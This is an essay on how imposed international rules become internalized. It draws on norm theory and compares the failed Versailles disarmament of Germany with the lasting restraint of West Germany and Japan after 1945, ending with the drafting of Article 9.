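# How Enforced International Rules Become Self-Sustaining, and Whether Restraint on Dangerous AI Could

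## What it means for an international rule to be internalized

In the study of international relations, internalization is the process by which states, and the officials, institutions and citizens within them, come to follow a rule because they believe it is right or because breaking it no longer occurs to them. The idea matters because no world government enforces international rules. Victors in a war may impose a rule on the defeated, a treaty may provide for inspections, and a strong alliance may punish violators, but armies eventually withdraw and alliances lose interest. Some rules lapse when that happens, while others last for decades more, even among some governments that were first forced to accept them.

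The second outcome is hard to explain if states obey only under pressure. Ian Hurd (1999) points out in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* that if a social order rested on coercion alone, we would expect enormous spending on surveillance and punishment, and little compliance whenever the enforcer looked away. Powerful states have good reason to want a cheaper way to secure compliance. In *Socialization and hegemonic power*, Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990) argued that a hegemon, a state strong enough to set rules for others, exercises power partly by changing what foreign elites believe. Where this succeeds, the rules can persist after the hegemon withdraws its troops.

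A norm is a shared standard of how actors of a given kind ought to behave. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, stress the "ought", which separates a norm from a regularity in behaviour. Colleagues would be outraged if an ambassador opened another embassy's sealed bag, but only surprised if an ambassador travelled to a new post by ship. A norm need not be good, since many people once believed slavery was right. Norms also vary in strength, and the strongest are taboos, which people hardly consider breaking, whatever the advantage. External enforcement means that another party secures compliance by inspection, punishment or reward.

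Hurd describes internalization as a change in how an actor understands its own interests, so that they come to include a standard from outside. Applying this idea to a state is a simplification, which Hurd admits is contentious. Only the people in a state can feel obligations, and a rule that a foreign ministry's lawyers have deeply internalized may mean little to the general staff or to voters.

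### Three reasons for keeping a rule

A government may keep a rule because it fears punishment, because it benefits from complying, or because it believes it ought to. Hurd calls these motives coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. Coercion and self-interest both involve weighing consequences, but Hurd distinguishes them by how well off they leave the actor. Coercion leaves it worse off than before the threat, even if giving in was sensible, while an actor that follows its self-interest ends up better off than it would with any other available option.

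Self-interest is harder to distinguish from legitimacy, because someone who obeys out of conviction is also pursuing an interest of a kind. Hurd therefore reserves the word "self-interested" for an actor that values no rule for its own sake and reassesses every rule at each decision. Such an actor may cooperate for years, but it will stop as soon as its incentives change. An actor that regards a rule as legitimate pursues its aims within the rule. Hurd adds that states obeying a rule against their own interests are therefore the wrong place to look for proof of legitimacy, because a state that has internalized the rule has already revised its idea of its interests and sees no conflict.

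*Three cultures of anarchy*, a chapter of Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), treats the same three reasons as degrees of internalization. Wendt's main example is sovereignty, the rule that states do not try to conquer one another. At the first degree, a state would break the rule if it could; only superior power stopped Napoleon, Hitler and Saddam Hussein. At the second, the government still considers breaking the rule and keeps checking whether doing so would serve its interests. At the third, it no longer considers breaking the rule at all. Wendt illustrates this with the United States, which does not conquer the Bahamas even though probably no other state could prevent it. Conquest might well cost more than it brought in, but Wendt doubts that anyone in Washington has ever made that calculation. If so, the calculation can hardly explain why the United States holds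 back. Wendt thinks a better explanation is that the United States accepts the Bahamas' right to exist.

That argument is suggestive, but people also skip calculations when the answer is obvious, and it may be obvious that the Bahamas are not worth taking. Wendt has a partial reply. What counts as "paying" depends on what a state values, and the United States was once willing to accept the losses involved in conquering the Native Americans. Hurd looks at borders more generally. Many have no defences, and others are indefensible. Canada, for example, could not hold off an American invasion however much it spent. If force alone upheld such borders, states ought to disappear often, yet Hurd could count only one state, South Vietnam, that conquest had eliminated against its will between 1945 and the late 1990s. This is strong evidence against coercion as the general explanation, but weaker evidence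 against self-interest, because conquest may have stopped being worthwhile. Hurd concedes that one can always construct such an explanation after the fact.

One reason can also replace another over time. In Hurd's account, most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest, and some later gain a legitimacy that depends on neither. Perhaps every modern liberal democracy has such a history. Coercion breeds resentment, so an order that relies on it tends either to collapse or to become less coercive by making its practices acceptable. How long the resulting order lasts depends partly on how deeply states internalize it. Wendt argues that deeply shared ideas are the hardest to change, whether they are ugly or benign. States that have come to define themselves by their enmity will find it harder to make peace than states that fight only because they must.

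### The life cycle of a norm

Hurd and Wendt classify motives. Finnemore and Sikkink's "life cycle" is the usual starting point for explaining how a norm goes from a few people's conviction to general habit. They drew it largely from the history of women's suffrage and the laws of war. It has three stages, and different people act for different reasons in each.

Norms emerge through "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong ideas about proper conduct who try to persuade others. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders of the time treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could protect medics and the wounded and still win. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain why such people campaign without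 referring to empathy, altruism or sincere belief, since they often give up a good deal to do it. Entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from, either one they build for the purpose, like the Red Cross, or an existing one, such as the United Nations.

If a norm's advocates persuade enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point. This rarely happens before about a third of the world's states have adopted it, and it matters which states adopt it, because some can defeat the norm's purpose by staying out. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 in the United States. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines moved much faster. About 60 states supported it in May 1997, and France and Britain, which both produced the weapon, joined them in the middle of the year.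 By December, 124 states had accepted the Ottawa treaty, and the ban spread even though the United States refused to accept it.

This rapid spread is the second stage, the "cascade". Governments adopt the norm even where no domestic movement demands it. States that already follow it, together with international organizations and campaign networks, press the rest to adopt it, using praise, criticism and sometimes material sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink identify three motives for giving in to this pressure. Governments want legitimacy abroad, which also helps them at home, because citizens judge their rulers partly by what other countries say about them. Governments also want to belong, and their leaders want to be well regarded by others and to think well of themselves.

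In the third stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm. Few still discuss whether women should vote. Professions and bureaucracies now maintain the norm. Medical schools, staff colleges and law faculties teach students what to value as well as what to do, and graduates carry those values into government. Repeated cooperation also helps. Finnemore and Sikkink draw on an older theory of European integration, which holds that officials who solve technical problems together develop a habit of trusting one another, and that this habit slowly changes how they see themselves. Not every norm reaches this stage. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the temperance norm never reached its tipping point.

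A rule that victors impose on a defeated country doesn't fit this sequence well, because the laws, new offices and retraining arrive before anyone there has been through the persuasion or peer pressure. But if habit and professional training can change convictions gradually, even inadvertently, as Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, then these third-stage mechanisms might internalize a rule without the first two stages. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Hurd's remark that coercion can turn into legitimacy establishes only that it is possible.

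### Norms that stay in dispute

Internalization, the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, may be the weakest part of their account. They describe compliance with an internalized norm as almost automatic, but the ban on torture doesn't fit that description well. International law allows no exceptions to the ban, and hardly any government will defend torture openly, yet governments still torture. Either the ban is not internalized, or internalization means something other than automatic obedience.

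García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, takes the second approach and treats a norm as internalized when it has three kinds of acceptance at once: formal validity in law, recognition in the regular dealings of the groups concerned, and a fit with individuals' own background and experience. All three concern whether people accept the norm as valid, not whether they always comply. Internalized norms remain subject to contestation, or open dispute over whether a norm is valid or what it requires, and arguing about how to apply a norm can be one way people absorb it. García Iommi also adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another.

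Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, similarly object that the life cycle treats a norm's meaning as fixed once international institutions adopt it, and drops domestic actors from the account just when they begin to reinterpret the norm. The life cycle also covers opponents only briefly. Some, called "antipreneurs" in the literature, defend the status quo against a new norm, while "saboteurs" undermine existing norms. Orchard and Wiener distinguish disputes about a norm's validity from disputes about its application. This is probably the critics' most useful distinction for judging whether a norm is in decline. A parliament still treats a ban on war as its standard when it debates whether a particular deployment breaches the ban, but not when it debates whether there should be a ban.

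*Beyond internalization* (Stimmer 2019) identifies four ways that disputes of both kinds can end, by separating the norm a government cites to justify itself (the "frame") from the action it says should follow (the "claim"). *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer 2025) works through the cases.

Agreement on both is norm clarification, whether states accept a new reading, reject it or compromise. After the attacks of September 2001, most states accepted, openly or tacitly, that self-defence could justify force against a state that willingly harboured the attackers, a reading they had disputed in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2008 they rejected France's proposal to invoke the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine about shielding populations from atrocities, to deliver cyclone relief to Myanmar without its government's consent. Disagreement on both is an impasse. For example, the United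 States defended Kosovo's independence as a unique case, while Russia opposed it on the grounds of Serbia's territorial integrity.

The mixed endings matter more for imposed rules. States may agree on the norm but disagree about the action, which Stimmer calls norm recognition. The shared norm still limits what they can respectably do. In norm neglect, they agree on the action but not on the norm. Stimmer considers neglect more volatile, because a government that has never committed itself to the principle can later present its cooperation as a one-off compromise. Acting together may also draw that government towards the principle over time. A defeated state that disarms because it must, while the victors think disarmament is right, is close to norm neglect.

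### When a norm and an interest look alike

Simple arithmetic shows why motives are hard to infer from conduct. Hurd notes that a risk-neutral actor deciding whether to break a rule will compare the benefit with the punishment multiplied by the probability of suffering it. Suppose a government would gain G from breaking a rule, has a probability p of being detected, and would always suffer a penalty S if detected. With no other motive, it complies if pS is at least as large as G.

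Internalization adds a cost that does not depend on getting caught. Hurd writes of "psychic costs", and Finnemore and Sikkink, quoting the social theorist Jon Elster, of embarrassment, anxiety, guilt and shame. The legal study *Creating and Enforcing Norms* puts internalized values first among the things that uphold norms, ahead of other people's disapproval and their refusal to deal with the offender. Those last two come from outside and so belong in S. Call the internal cost C. The government then complies if

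pS + C ≥ G.

Suppose the gain is 10, the chance of detection 0.5 and the penalty 30. The expected penalty is 15, so the government complies even if C is zero. If the inspectors leave and the chance of detection falls to 0.1, the expected penalty drops to 3, and the government complies only if C is at least 7. Etzioni (2000), in *Social Norms: Internalization, Persuasion, and History*, reports the widely held view that strong social norms lighten the burden on law enforcement. In this example, an internal cost of 7 replaces 7 units of expected punishment.

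An ally's promise of defence can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an ally promises to defend the country, as the United States does for Japan, so that the forbidden weapons would add little to its safety. The gain from having them falls from 10 to 2, which is less than the expected penalty of 3, and the government complies even without a norm.

One such country might have a gain of 10 and an internal cost of 8, and another a gain of 2 and an internal cost of zero. Each faces an expected penalty of 3 and complies, so an observer who sees only that neither has built the weapons cannot tell them apart. If the ally withdraws and the second country's gain returns to 10, that country breaks the rule. The first would still comply at a gain of 10, because its penalty and internal cost add up to 11. At a gain of 15 it would also break the rule, so internalization in this sense is a matter of how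 much temptation a state can withstand.

The inequality describes Wendt's second degree better than the third, where the government makes no comparison at all and C is at best a stand-in for an option that never comes up. If an internalized rule changes what a state wants, it may also work by shrinking G instead of raising C. A government that sees no glory in conquest, for example, has less to gain from it. A small G is therefore hard to interpret, because it can result from an ally's protection or from the norm itself. C may also belong to someone other than the people in charge. If a cynical cabinet keeps a rule only because its voters believe in it, the cabinet is responding to a penalty, even though the society has internalized the rule.

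### Evidence that separates them

How often states follow a rule is weak evidence of why they follow it. Hurd argues that a compliance rate of 70 per cent, or even 98, would be consistent with any of the three motives. Better evidence comes from situations in which the three motives would lead states to act in different ways.

The most direct evidence that a rule has been internalized is behaviour after enforcement ends. If inspections stop and states still comply, fear of inspectors was not the reason. But enforcement seldom ends completely. An occupying power may withdraw but keep its bases, or trading partners may still be ready to punish violations that inspectors no longer look for. Laws and budgets are also hard to change, so a state may keep complying for a few years after the enforcer leaves for that reason alone.

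Behaviour under temptation is more revealing, because that is when the two countries above would act differently. Temptation may come when a new threat appears, an ally wavers, or the forbidden weapon becomes cheap. A state that still complies when the gain from breaking the rule is 10 and the expected penalty is 3 must have an internal cost C of at least 7, but we can't infer what it would do if the gain were 15. Restraint is also evidence of a norm only if the expected penalty is too small to explain it alone. This remains hard to establish for nuclear weapons, since states may refrain from using them because of a taboo or simply because they fear retaliation.

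Records of private deliberation are the most direct evidence of motive. Hurd argues that if self-interest sustains a rule, officials should be continually reassessing whether following it benefits them, and that this process should be observable. Minutes and diaries can show whether anyone raised the forbidden option and why colleagues dismissed it. "It would be wrong" suggests that they had internalized the rule, while "we would be caught" suggests that they feared punishment, though officials sometimes make the second argument because they expect it to persuade a hard-headed audience. If the records contain no discussion of the option, the Bahamas problem returns, because the norm may be deeply held or the option may simply have been unattractive. Hurd also warns that people may not know their own motives.

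Violators' excuses are also evidence. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took this as a sign that it recognized the emerging norm, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. An excuse may be insincere, but it reliably shows that the speaker expects an audience to care. Denying the act or claiming a special case does not challenge the rule itself, as calling the rule wrong would. For example, President George W. Bush insisted that the United States did not torture while his administration defended interrogation methods that others considered torture. Stimmer finds that the United States largely abandoned its interpretation of the torture ban as criticism grew.

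Reactions to a violation are evidence of whether those reacting have internalized the rule. When Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of states reversed the conquest by force. Hurd counts it as a sign of legitimacy when other centres of power come to the aid of a threatened institution, but cautions that they may have acted from interest or under pressure. In this case, Kuwait's oil may have been one such interest. Condemnation is stronger evidence when the government issuing it has something to lose, as when it rebukes its own ally. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) argues that courts, tribunals and commissions of inquiry develop a norm by deciding what counts as breaking it, so a violation may leave the norm clearer than before. Evidence of internalization within the violating state has to come from domestic reactions, such as resignations, leaks, lawsuits and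 lost votes, because a foreign government's protest doesn't show whether the country's own officials and citizens regard the rule as theirs.

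## Why the 1945 occupations took root when the Versailles disarmament failed

The Allies disarmed Germany twice within thirty years. The limits they set in 1919 held only while the Allies were prepared to enforce them, and Germany openly repudiated those limits in 1935. In 1945 the Allies disarmed Japan as well as Germany. Both countries rearmed within about ten years, at American urging, but they built forces for defence inside an alliance, and for more than four decades neither sent troops into combat abroad. Nobody was forcing them to hold back, and the United States often wished they would do more.

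The settlements imposed on Germany after the two world wars are about as close as history comes to repeating an experiment on the same country. But so much differed the second time that comparing them can't identify a single cause without evidence from other cases.

### The Versailles limits

The Treaty of Versailles's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (Nuremberg Trials Project, 1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and allowed it only to keep order and guard the frontiers. The treaty abolished conscription, dissolved the General Staff, and banned Germany from making or importing tanks, armoured cars or poison gas. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five, which kept the army from building a reserve by training short-service recruits and sending them home. Even universities and shooting clubs had to stay out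 of military matters. The Spectator (1919) reported in May that the navy would shrink to six battleships, some smaller vessels and 15,000 men, with no submarines, and that Germany would have no air force.

The Versailles disarmament clauses opened with a promise that German disarmament would make possible a general limitation of armaments. The German delegation offered to accept the main ideas, including the end of conscription, if Germany could join the League of Nations at once as an equal and other states did the same within two years. According to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, the Allies replied that Germany had forced the growth of armaments and must disarm first, and unconditionally. France kept conscription, and the general limitation never came, so the rule applied only to countries that had lost the war.

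Germany's National Assembly accepted the treaty under threat of invasion and a continuing blockade. The introduction to *The Versailles Treaty* (1919) in German History in Documents and Images describes how conservatives and nationalists presented the arms limits as a plan to leave Germany permanently defenceless against France. Few politicians stood to gain by contradicting them.

### Inspection and evasion

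Enforcement was serious at first. Allied control commissions could send inspectors anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at German expense, and demand any document they thought necessary. But people who held weapons were uncooperative from the outset, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. The army missed its March 1920 deadline for shrinking to 100,000 men, and the Allies extended it to January 1921. Meanwhile the army hid weapons and armed and trained an illegal paramilitary force, the "black Reichswehr". TIME reported that the Allies once gave Germany thirty days to submit to a general inspection because they did not believe it had disarmed.

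Germany's worst violations took place in Soviet Russia, where no inspector could go. The two countries, both outcasts of the postwar order, came to terms at Rapallo in 1922. The German army then ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a gas-testing site on the Volga, which kept up its knowledge of weapons the treaty denied it. This work went on until 1933, so most of the secret evasion happened under the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler.

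Some Germans did object. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the Soviet arrangements, the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in parliament, and the cabinet fell the next day. The scandal gave any German defenders of the treaty's limits a chance to speak up, but Scheidemann objected at least as much to the army operating outside parliament's control as to the breach of the treaty, and the work in the Soviet Union continued. In 1931 a German court sent the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing an article on the secret air programme. A country that had internalized the rule would more likely have punished the people who broke it than those who disclosed the violation.

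A few days before Scheidemann spoke, the Allies had agreed to withdraw the military control commission, which left on 31 January 1927. Most of the air inspectors had left in 1922 and the naval inspectors in 1924. Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. Yet according to the U.S. State Department notes, the Allied ambassadors who supervised the treaty were still dissatisfied with the state of the German army in March 1931.

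On 16 March 1935 Hitler announced a law that restored conscription and provided for 36 divisions. The League's Council condemned this without a dissenting vote, with Denmark abstaining. Germany replied that the Council's members had no right to judge it, and no penalty followed. Two months after the condemnation, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, including submarines. On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which Versailles had demilitarized.

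Germany had accepted the demilitarization of the Rhineland twice. According to *The Rhineland Crisis (1936)*, an earlier German government reaffirmed it in the Locarno Pact of 1925, partly to ease Germany's way into the League. When Hitler's government broke the pact, its memorandum, printed in *Dokumente zu den Verhandlungen über den Vertrag von Locarno* (1936), argued that France had already made it void by allying with the Soviet Union. The argument was weak, but the government evidently felt it needed an excuse for breaking an agreement that Germany had negotiated. In 1935, it had simply denied that anyone could judge Germany.

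In the inequality pS + C ≥ G, the inspectors supplied the chance of detection p, the occupying troops backed the penalty S, and the internal cost C was close to zero in the army and low almost everywhere else. The limits worked for a while, and Germany could not have fought a major war in 1930. But few Germans came to believe in the limits, so the limits failed once p and S fell.

### What the victors did differently

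In November 1918 Germany signed an armistice while its army was still on foreign soil. The troops marched home, most Germans never saw an occupying soldier, and nationalists could claim that civilians had betrayed an undefeated army. In 1945 Germany surrendered unconditionally, and the Allies occupied the whole country and took over its government. Japan also surrendered and was fully occupied, but its cabinet and ministries kept working under orders from General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters.

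The occupiers then tried to remove the people responsible. In the three western zones of Germany, tribunals handled about 3.66 million cases. They classed about 1,700 people as major offenders and 23,000 as offenders, but classed roughly a million as "followers", most of whom received a fine or less, and cleared 1.2 million. In Japan the occupation barred about 210,000 people from public life. Around four-fifths of them were former military officers, and fewer than one in a hundred were civil servants. Neither purge lasted. A West German law of 1951 gave most dismissed officials a right to return, and by 1952 nearly everyone purged in Japan could resume a career.

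The new institutions outlasted the purges. MacArthur's staff drafted Japan's constitution, which came into force in May 1947. It made parliament supreme, reduced the emperor to a symbol and, in Article 9, renounced war. A land reform cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth. West Germany's 1949 constitution left education, policing and most administration to the states, because the Western occupiers wanted no future national government to hold as much power as Hitler's had.

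The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to pay reparations, which the Allies set in 1921 at 132 billion gold marks. After 1945 the Western powers dismantled some German factories, but West Germany also received about 1.4 billion dollars under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, and Japan received roughly 2 billion dollars in other American aid. Both countries then entered alliances. Japan signed a security treaty with the United States in 1951, and West Germany joined NATO in 1955, having promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

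The alliance also changed the rule. The victors had set out to leave both countries without any armed forces, but by the mid-1950s they were planning for a West German army of about 500,000, five times the Versailles ceiling. The rule that lasted limited how these countries armed and what they used force for, and their own leaders had helped to shape it. Germans might have seen Versailles differently if the Allies had renegotiated it in 1925 instead of failing to enforce it in 1935.

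### Three routes of socialization

In *Socialization and hegemonic power*, Ikenberry and Kupchan describe three routes by which a dominant state's norms reach the leaders of weaker ones.

In normative persuasion, diplomats, exchanges and foreign study change the beliefs of a country's leaders, who then change its policy. In external inducement, the dominant state first uses money or threats to change a policy, and belief follows. This can happen because leaders who have given in need a principle to justify themselves at home, or because their rivals see a political advantage in the new ideas. People also dislike acting against their beliefs and tend to bring the two into line. And officials who spend years in joint institutions may absorb those institutions' assumptions. Internal reconstruction requires an occupation or an empire. The dominant state takes control of the country and rebuilds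 its institutions, and leaders slowly come to regard these as their own.

President Woodrow Wilson relied almost entirely on persuasion in 1918 and 1919. Crowds in France and Britain cheered his programme of disarmament, free trade and a league of nations, but victory in the war had strengthened the conservatives there, and Wilson had no aid or military guarantee to offer their governments in return. Ikenberry and Kupchan blame the failure on this lack of political and material incentives. In 1945 the United States had plenty of both. It first tried to use a loan to make Britain open its trade and its currency, but this drained British reserves within weeks. It then offered gentler terms through the Marshall Plan and accepted that European governments would keep managing their economies and paying for welfare. Germany and Japan went through internal reconstruction.

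Ikenberry and Kupchan conclude from these cases and two colonial ones that socialization happens mainly after wars and political crises, that it has to reach the ruling elite, and that it usually follows coercion. Their study of 1919 concerns the victors, but when these conditions are applied to Germany, only the one about elites helps explain the failure. Germany had a crisis in 1918, with a revolution and the fall of the emperor, and it had been coerced, but it lacked an elite that stood to gain by embracing the settlement.

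Wang (2003), in *Hegemony and socialisation of the mass public*, thinks this focus on elites leaves out half of the process. Official propaganda can change what a population believes, particularly when events seem to confirm it, and a dominant state can bring about some of those events, such as an economic recovery. The new beliefs may then outlast the effort that produced them. In a democracy, they may be enough to sustain cooperation, because even leaders who never shared them will cooperate if their voters expect it.

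Ikenberry and Kupchan argue that beliefs really changed in Japan, because policy was transformed even though many of the same people and organizations stayed in charge. The large conglomerates still dominated industry, and much of the pre-war bureaucracy survived. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the surviving officials now answered to a powerful parliament under a new constitution and depended on an American ally. An ambitious bureaucrat whose beliefs had not changed might have behaved in much the same way.

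### Rival explanations

Total defeat in 1945 seems to have opened the question of what Japan should become without settling it. Defeat is the simplest explanation for why the occupations took root, since bombing had destroyed the cities of both Japan and Germany and nobody could pretend that the army had been winning. But if the shock of defeat produced antimilitarism, it should have been strongest while memories were fresh. *Where do norms come from?* (Miyashita 2006) finds that supporters of rearmament outnumbered opponents in Japanese polls from the early 1950s, and that support for revising the constitution was higher in that decade than in the 1970s and 1980s. The Korean War explains part of this support, since Japan then had almost no forces of its own.

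A related explanation is that defeat discredited the old elites. After 1918 the German high command shifted the blame for defeat onto civilians, and in 1925 voters made its former chief, Paul von Hindenburg, president. Nothing like that happened after 1945. But the purges were too shallow to support the idea that a new class of people took over. Nobusuke Kishi, whom the Americans had imprisoned as a suspected war criminal, became prime minister of Japan in 1957. The military profession did lose its standing, and in Japan the purge fell mostly on the military. That loss of standing may have been what mattered for restraining the use of force.

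The most important difference between the two cases is probably that local leaders gained from the settlement after 1945. German politicians who tried to fulfil the Versailles terms received little in return and became targets for right-wing gunmen, who murdered Matthias Erzberger, who had signed the armistice, in 1921 and the foreign minister Walther Rathenau in 1922. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, could show voters the end of the occupation and a place in the Western alliance, and won an absolute majority in 1957. Shigeru Yoshida, prime minister of Japan for most of the period from 1946 to 1954, ended the occupation of his country while keeping its military spending low.

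Ikenberry and Kupchan find a similar pattern in British rule in India and Egypt. In India the British built up an English-speaking class of lawyers, teachers and officials whose careers depended on British institutions, and many of them came to believe in British ideas of law and government. In Egypt, which Britain occupied in 1882, the British governed through the existing landlords and merchants, who cooperated only as long as they benefited. When that cooperation broke down, Britain had to rely on force. The number of British officials in Egypt rose from 286 in 1896 to 662 in 1906, and the rural security system employed some 50,000 informants. Egypt became formally independent in 1922. In India, the class that Britain had created later used liberal principles to argue for independence, which shows that an occupier can spread a norm without controlling how people apply it.

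Gains for local leaders are still a form of self-interest. They can explain why Adenauer and Yoshida accepted the settlement, but not why successors who faced different incentives kept to it.

Prosperity is a more likely explanation for that persistence. Ikenberry and Kupchan suggest that European leaders found American economic ideas more attractive because growth accompanied them, and Miyashita argues that rapid growth after 1960 persuaded more Japanese that the American alliance brought peace and wealth. But prosperity did not guarantee compliance. The German economy recovered between 1924 and 1929, largely on American loans, yet the flying school at Lipetsk opened in 1925. Five good years may have been too few. It may also matter that Germans in the 1920s thought they had recovered despite Versailles, whereas after 1945 growth seemed connected to the settlement.

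The Soviet Union had helped Germany evade disarmament in the 1920s, but after 1945 the Soviet threat made West Germany and Japan want American protection. The Cold War also gave the United States a reason to rebuild its former enemies, though not the only one. In early 1945, before the quarrel with Moscow had taken shape, President Roosevelt approved a plan to bring a reformed Germany into a liberal trading system.

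A common enemy explains why Germany and Japan allied with the United States much better than it explains their military restraint. Fear of the Soviet Union was a reason to build more weapons, and American officials repeatedly said so. The restraint also outlasted the Cold War. Berger, in *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan*, uses the Gulf War of 1991 as a test. A purely self-interested government would have sent a small force to help keep its American protection. Officials in both countries recommended this, but antimilitarist feeling at home ruled it out, which is fairly good evidence of a norm.

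Allied soldiers occupied only the Rhineland after 1918 and left within twelve years, while American troops still had bases in Germany and Japan eighty years after the surrender. Their presence made a violent reversal almost unthinkable. But soldiers alone do not produce conviction, since British troops stayed in Egypt for decades without persuading Egyptians to adopt British norms. It is harder to establish whether conviction in Germany and Japan could have survived without American troops.

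### Other defeated countries

Miyashita briefly lists several countries that did not become antimilitarist after losing a major war, including France after Napoleon, the Confederate states after the American Civil War, and Italy after 1945.

The victors occupied part of France from 1815 to 1818, and the restored monarchy owed them its throne. They soon readmitted France to their councils, and in 1823 it sent an army into Spain. Nobody had tried to teach the French to renounce force, and the victors used force freely themselves.

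The American South after the Civil War is the closest case of internal reconstruction without lasting protection. Federal troops backed new state constitutions that gave Black men the vote, and new officeholders came to power who depended on those constitutions for their positions. In 1877 the federal government stopped using soldiers to protect the last of these state governments. Over the following decades white politicians took the vote away from most Black southerners. The parallel is loose, because the norm was racial equality rather than restraint in war and the occupier belonged to the same country. But it shows that new institutions, new leaders and about ten years of occupation can all fail if the enforcer leaves while a powerful part of the population still rejects the rule.

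Italy is the most awkward case for the view that the alliance alone explains German and Japanese restraint. It lost the war, received Marshall aid, joined NATO in 1949, grew rich and hosted American bases. Its 1948 constitution rejects war as a means of settling international disputes. Yet Italy sent forces to the Gulf in 1991, and Berger finds no other country with an antimilitarism as intense as that of Germany and Japan. Italy had changed sides in 1943, and many Italians could remember the war's end as a victory of the resistance over fascism. It also never had an occupation that completely rebuilt the state. Either difference could explain the contrast, and we cannot tell which from the Italian case.

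Finland complied with imposed arms limits for forty-three years without internalizing them, because its far stronger neighbour, the Soviet Union, expected it to. Finland had fought alongside Germany against the Soviets, and its 1947 peace treaty limited the army to 34,400 men, the navy to 4,500 and the air force to 3,000 men and 60 combat aircraft. The treaty also banned submarines, bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons. When Finland wanted missiles for air defence, it asked the other parties first, and they agreed in 1963 to read the ban as allowing defensive ones. But Finland also kept conscription and a large trained reserve, and Finnish society never turned against its army.

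In September 1990, with Soviet power collapsing and Germany about to reunite, the Finnish government declared that the limits no longer applied, except for the ban on nuclear weapons, which it had also accepted in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two years later it ordered 64 American fighters, enough on their own to exceed the old ceiling. In 1985, Finland's years of compliance would have made it look similar to West Germany and Japan, but it dropped the limits almost as soon as the pressure was gone.

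### The protection that never ended

West Germany and Japan have never faced that test. The occupations formally ended in the 1950s, but the United States still promised to defend both countries and kept troops there, which made the promise credible. While that protection lasted, neither country needed nuclear weapons or large independent forces as badly as it otherwise would have. The alliance kept G in the inequality small, so we cannot tell from their restraint how large C had become.

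Miyashita doubts that public support for modest forces and the peace constitution could have lasted without the American guarantee. Most Japanese always wanted to keep their forces at the existing size, but support for an increase grew in the late 1960s and again around 1980, when American plans to reduce commitments in Asia made people feel less safe. Berger, who gives culture far more weight, also expects rapid change if the alliances collapsed while new threats appeared, or if an enemy attacked German or Japanese cities.

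The Gulf War showed that Germany and Japan would refuse to fight in a distant war even when refusing annoyed the United States, their protector, but not whether they would refuse to arm themselves if that protection ended and the danger were close to home. Ikenberry and Kupchan acknowledge a version of this problem when they write that norms are easiest to observe once a dominant state's material power declines. Their study stops at the early stages, and they think it quite likely that Germany would have moved towards political reform without an occupation. The record after 1945 therefore makes it probable that both countries internalized restraint, particularly where it led them to disappoint the United States, but it remains unknown how much insecurity that restraint could survive.

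## Japan and Article 9

A victorious army drafted Article 9 of Japan's constitution, and Japan has kept this rule of restraint for almost eighty years. In the first paragraph, the Japanese people give up war for good and promise not to settle international disputes by using force or threatening to use it. The second paragraph bars Japan from ever maintaining "land, sea, and air forces" or any other "war potential". It also denies the state the right of belligerency, which lawyers usually read as the legal rights of a country at war.

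The text of Article 9 has not changed since it took effect in May 1947, yet Japan has destroyers, fighter aircraft and, since March 2026, missiles with an expected range of more than 1,000 kilometres. Whether Japan internalized the article therefore depends on the rule in question. The ban on having armed forces held for about three years, while the ban on sending them to fight abroad still held in late 2026.

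### Who wrote it

American officers drafted Article 9 in February 1946, but the idea of renouncing war may have been Japanese. Prime Minister Kijūrō Shidehara had set up a committee to revise the Meiji constitution, and the committee's cautious proposals kept the armed forces. After a newspaper printed a version of the proposals on 1 February, MacArthur told his staff to write a constitution instead. His instructions required Japan to give up war even for preserving its security. Charles Kades, the lawyer who supervised the drafting, struck out the words about security because he thought every country had a right to defend itself. The Americans handed over their text on 13 February, after little more than a week's work.

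Historians still disagree about who first proposed Article 9. MacArthur later told the United States Senate that Shidehara had proposed renouncing war at a private meeting on 24 January 1946, and Shidehara also claimed the idea in his memoirs. No official record of the conversation exists, and both men had reasons to credit Shidehara. By 1951, when both accounts were public, the United States wanted Japan to rearm, so MacArthur had an interest in sharing responsibility for the article. Crediting a Japanese author also made it easier to defend in Japan. Some of Shidehara's ministers thought he had been as surprised by the American draft as they were. But MacArthur and Shidehara both wanted to keep the emperor on the throne, and a dramatic renunciation of war would have helped persuade the other Allies to leave him there.

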